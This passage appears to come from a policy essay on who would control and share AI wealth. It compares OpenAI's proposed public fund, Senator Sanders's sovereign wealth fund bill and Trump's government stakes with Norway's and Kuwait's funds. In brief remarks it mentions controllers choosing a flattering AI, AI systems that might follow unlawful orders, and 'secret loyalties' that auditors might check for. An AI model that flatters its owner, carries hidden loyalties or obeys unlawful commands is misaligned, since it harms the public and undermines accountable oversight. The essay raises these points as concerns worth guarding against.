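Some writers are more confident that a person who controlled a superintelligence would treat others well. They argue that most rulers who caused great suffering did so for practical reasons. Russian nobles exploited their serfs for income, and many dictators feared violent overthrow. Bad information also did great harm. In 1959 a Soviet official in Ryazan promised to triple meat deliveries, then had so many animals slaughtered that he wrecked the region's farming. A controller with a loyal and honest superintelligence would be rich, safe and well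 informed. On this view, most people wish others at least slightly well, and a controller with centuries to reflect would probably become kinder.

If AI raised world output a thousandfold and one person owned all of it, giving away 1 percent would provide everyone else with about ten times today's average income. This could happen even if, as Carvalho claims, elites would have no incentive to support a basic income, because a gift that costs the owner so little needs only mild goodwill.

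People who want checks in place before the windfall cite different historical cases. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians tolerably but presided over atrocities in the Congo, where nobody could hold him to account. He wanted Congolese labour, whereas a controller of superintelligence would not need human labour. But American settlers mostly wanted Native Americans' land and had little use for their labour, and Native Americans were not safer for it. Even a well-meaning controller might force his religion or ideology on everyone, or choose an AI that flatters him, as many rulers have chosen flattering advisers. If several controllers competed, each might feel unable to spare even 1 percent of their resources for others.

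Oil states provide a closer comparison than either side's examples. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 in resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, according to Eibl and Hertog. In Equatorial Guinea, early deaths fell only from 263 per thousand births in 1971 to 109 in 2010. Basic clinics and vaccines would have cost the president's family a small part of its income, so rulers don't automatically help their people even when they can easily afford to. But the president feared being overthrown, so those who expect security to make rulers kinder can argue that he was never secure.

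If their case is right, citizens would gain wealth, but they would gain power only if the controller chose to give it up. Proponents expect him to allow free speech, and some hope he would eventually do roughly what most people want. But they also think a secure ruler is unlikely to bind himself in advance, because that would limit his freedom. Citizens would then have no way to make him stay generous. This would still be a form of sharing wealth without power, though a richer and perhaps kinder one. Someone who cares only about living standards might accept that, but it does not meet the aim in the argument's conclusion.

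### What each side should accept as evidence

One way to test the view that checks depend on the state's need for its citizens is to watch democracies as rents replace taxes. Norway's fund already pays for about a quarter of the budget. If it grew to pay for most of the budget and the Storting could still remove ministers several decades later, that would show that checks can outlast the state's need for taxes. It would still be unclear whether checks can outlast the need for workers and soldiers.

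The argument for early checks would be weaker if an established democracy lost its checks as its need for taxes fell, without a war or an earlier political crisis to explain the loss. Kuwait is only a partial example, because its emir could close the assembly from the start. AI development could also provide evidence before any windfall arrives. If developers cannot build systems that reliably refuse unlawful orders from the people in charge of them, one of the proposed replacements for human soldiers and officials will not work.

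People who expect a secure controller of superintelligence to share the windfall should accept evidence from rulers whose hold on power became more secure. Oman gives their view some support, since child deaths kept falling long after the Dhofar rebellion ended in the mid-1970s. But when protests spread to Oman in 2011, Sultan Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs, which suggests that he still responded to pressure.

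The king of Bhutan also gave away power, which rulers rarely do. He moved the country to elected government in the 2000s, although many of his subjects had not wanted the change. Earlier in his reign, in the early 1990s, about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people had fled or been driven out, and few have been able to return to vote.

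## Proposals to settle public ownership of AI wealth in advance

Norway claimed the resources under its seabed for the state in 1963, six years before the Ekofisk oil field was discovered. Several American proposals from 2026 would make a similar early claim on AI wealth. OpenAI proposed a public fund in April. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to take half the shares of the largest AI companies, and President Donald Trump suggested that the public might become the companies' partner.

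The Norwegian seabed had no private owners in 1963, but AI companies already have shareholders, who would have to give something up. The proposals differ in whether the public would receive only income from the companies or also gain some power over them.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI has proposed a fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (Thubron, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, 2026). The proposal leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the fund's first money would come from. The fund could invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI. Citizens would receive the returns directly, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

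Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give 5 percent of their shares to a government fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic, a rival developer, has also proposed national funds with stakes in AI, but Thubron reports that it was not part of the talks about giving the government shares.

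In August OpenAI awarded grants to 14 independent projects that build on its policy ideas, as it announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). By early December neither the company nor the government had announced a transfer of shares.

### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Senator Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate, would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, reducing an investor's 10 percent stake to 5 percent. If the company later issued 10 more shares to its staff, it would owe the fund another 10. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

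Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would cast all the fund's votes and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even when this reduced the company's profits.

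Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, cites Norway and Alaska as precedents and estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year could give everyone in the country more than $1,000. The table applies the same rate to Altman's smaller stake, using a population of 342 million. OpenAI's value comes from the November share sale described in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

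| | Value of the fund | Yearly payout at 5 percent | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI alone | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 |
| 5 percent of every company the bill covers | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
| 50 percent of every company the bill covers | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |

The bill does not guarantee everything promised in the press release. It only authorises Congress to spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year, after costs, and lets Congress divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care and housing. No payout may require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from company dividends. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders a total of $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Fast-growing companies rarely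 pay out 5 percent of their market value a year.

The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) listed only one sponsor and no later action. The bill will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will lead the next Congress, and Sanders plans to introduce several AI bills, according to *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

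### Trump's public stakes

On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner of the AI companies. He had already spoken to the companies but gave no details, according to Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*. The next day, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no legal mechanism for this existed. Trump had ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, but Columbia Gorge News reports that they had not established one by June 2026.

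His administration has instead taken stakes in companies one at a time. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven told CBS that the administration had acted without congressional approval. The largest investment is in the chipmaker Intel. The government took a stake of about 10 percent in August 2025, without a seat on the board, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The public's shares would therefore help Intel's managers in most disputes with other shareholders.

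In late November Trump said he had considered a federal stake in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. Townhall, a conservative outlet, reported in *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) that he had not raised the idea with the company by 1 December and that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, opposed it.

### Who would control each fund

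The table compares the American plans with Norway's fund and Kuwait's. "Undecided" means no law or agreement has settled the point. The Norwegian and Kuwaiti entries are public record.

| | What it takes, and when | Who appoints the managers | Who votes the shares | What citizens receive | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fund | Undecided; Altman suggested 5 percent of each leading AI company | Undecided | Undecided | Direct payments | Congress, if it creates the fund by law |
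| Sanders's bill | Half of each large AI company, starting 90 days after the bill becomes law | The president, from congressional lists, with the Senate's consent | The seven commissioners | Payments and services, if Congress votes the money | Congress, by ordinary law |
| Trump's stakes | Undecided for AI developers; about 10 percent of Intel in 2025 | Undecided | Undecided; at Intel, the government, mostly in line with the board | Undecided; perhaps a dividend | The president and the company, by agreement, unless Congress legislates |
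| Norway's fund | The state's net petroleum income, every year | The government appoints the central bank's board | The central bank's investment branch | Public services, through the budget | A simple majority of the Storting |
| Kuwait's fund | A tenth of state revenue, but since 2020 only in years of surplus | The cabinet; the finance minister chairs the board | The fund's managers | Public jobs, services and benefits | The emir, by decree, since 2024 |

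Citizens can have power over a fund without having much power over the companies it invests in. Norwegians control their fund through the Storting, but the fund holds small stakes in thousands of companies and can rarely decide what any of them does. Kuwaitis have no elected body that could control either their fund or the companies it invests in. The fund OpenAI proposes would resemble Norway's in this respect if it spread its investments as the paper suggests. Government stakes like the one in Intel would also give the public a share of the income without much control over the company.

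Sanders's bill is the only one of the three American plans that clearly shares control of AI companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article on his Senate office's website, he argues that the government's votes and equal representation on their boards would let it block harmful decisions. Abdul El-Sayed, then a Senate candidate in Michigan, went further in his campaign document *First, Do No Harm* (2026), which calls for the public to elect, or public bodies to appoint, a majority of the directors at leading AI companies.

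A government can also gain some control over a company without receiving income from it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government received a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad, but pays no dividends.

### Deficits, property and uncertain profits

Norway saved money it did not need for its budget. The American government has no such surplus and borrowed nearly $1.8 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. Fortune (2026) therefore asks where the money for a government investment in AI would come from.

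If companies paid a tax in shares, the government would not have to buy them. But if Congress then sent $350 billion a year from the fund to households, it would have to keep borrowing money that this income could have replaced. The public would own shares while owing debt, and would gain only if the shares earned more than the interest cost. Norway's law avoids this choice by requiring its fund to cover the budget deficit first.

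The levy would also take half of existing shareholders' stake without payment. These shareholders include pension savers and Norway's own fund, which has large holdings of technology shares. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, describes the bill as seizing property. Sanders replies that the companies built their models from books, art and other work by millions of people whom they did not pay. That is a reason for the companies to owe the public something, but it does not explain why they should owe half, or why a chipmaker should owe the same share as a company that trains models.

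American courts would probably have to decide whether Sanders's levy is a tax or a taking of property, for which the constitution requires compensation. In a similar dispute over waterfalls, Norway's Supreme Court upheld the state's claim only narrowly, even though the Norwegian law mostly set conditions for future buyers. Sanders's levy would instead fall on existing shareholders.

The shares might also end up worth much less than $7 trillion. OpenAI delayed its stock market listing and turned to private investors. It first sought at least $30 billion from them at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, according to Nairametrics. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty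 making a profit.

Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear any losses, but this is true only in the sense that the government would not have paid for its shares. If the shares halved in value, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion and the payment would fall from about $1,000 to about $500, perhaps during a recession in which people were also losing their jobs. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, though a later Congress could rescue one with other money. OpenAI's proposal deals with the risk better, because its fund could also own businesses that would gain from cheap AI even if AI developers did not.

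### The government as owner and regulator

Suppose a new safety rule would delay an AI product and reduce its developer's value by $100 billion. The public would lose $5 billion if it owned 5 percent of the company, and $50 billion if it owned half. The larger the stake, the more reason politicians who have promised voters a rising payment would have to oppose the rule. DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a personal interest in the teams.

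Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of such stakes overlook their civic benefits. Sanders's bill tries to manage the conflict by naming public safety as one of the fund's goals and requiring the commissioners to publish their votes at least every three months. Norway handled a similar conflict by separating Statoil from the agency that regulated it, but the company still became politically powerful.

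A government could also use its shares for its own ends. The White House did not need shares to influence Nvidia. According to CBS News, it was instrumental in the return of the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November. Shares would also give it a formal vote. Trump has a private interest in the company too. A financial disclosure released on 19 November showed purchases of up to $265,000 in Nvidia stock during September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The White House has said that independent managers handle his investments.

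Under Sanders's bill, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove similarly protected members of other commissions while their lawsuits continued.

### Whether a later law could empty the fund

Congress could abolish Sanders's fund by passing another law. It could also keep the fund but approve no payments, because the bill only authorises them. A stake based on an agreement between a president and a company has even less protection, since a later president might sell it.

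Kuwait has weakened a savings rule by ordinary law. From 1976 the state had to put a tenth of its revenue into a fund for future generations. In 2020, when money was short, the government and the National Assembly, then still an elected check, agreed to require the transfer only in years of surplus.

Alaska's constitution protects the state's oil fund but not the yearly dividend it pays residents. A 1976 amendment bars the state from spending the fund's principal, and the fund has lasted for 50 years. Politicians still decide each year how much of its income residents receive. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2017 that residents had no automatic right to the full amount under the traditional formula, and Sanders's bill lists payments that fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

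An amendment to the US Constitution would give an AI fund similar protection, but it normally needs approval from two thirds of both chambers of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Regular payments might also protect the fund by giving nearly every voter a reason to defend it. Alaska's experience suggests that voters may find it easier to protect the fund itself than the size of their payments.

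### Whether the public could restrain the AI companies

Sanders's bill would add a check on the people who control the AI systems, because public directors could learn what a company was building and vote against its plans. As described so far, OpenAI's fund and Trump's stakes would not add such a check.

How much the public directors could stop depends on each company's rules. Suppose a board has ten members, five of them chosen by the fund. If the chief executive needs the board's approval to release a new system, the five public directors can block the release by denying it a majority. But if the chief executive can release it without approval, they would need a sixth vote to stop it. With the public majority El-Sayed proposes, the public directors could stop it without the other directors' votes.

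The bill would also forbid the commission to use its votes to coordinate how competitors behave. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, objects that government directors would bring a single agenda to rival companies, and it quotes the shared goals that the bill would set for the fund. Supporters can point to the ban on coordination in reply. The ban might protect competition, but it could also prevent the commission from making two rival companies delay equally dangerous systems at the same time.

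The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want governments to regulate AI companies and build public models. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) cites Apertus, a public Swiss model, as an example. Apertus is more transparent than the leading commercial models but much less capable. Such a model gives people an alternative to commercial AI, but it could do little to restrain someone who controlled a far stronger system.

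None of these ownership plans would do much to restrain a president who was himself the controller. The Sanders bill neither requires AI systems to refuse unlawful orders nor provides for outside auditors to look for secret loyalties. People who worry about a superintelligence windfall have proposed both safeguards. The bill's commissioners could oppose a company that helped a president abuse his power, but they would owe their posts partly to a president. Sanders also told McQue that he wants a ban on developing superintelligence, which would restrict the companies whether or not the public owned shares in them.
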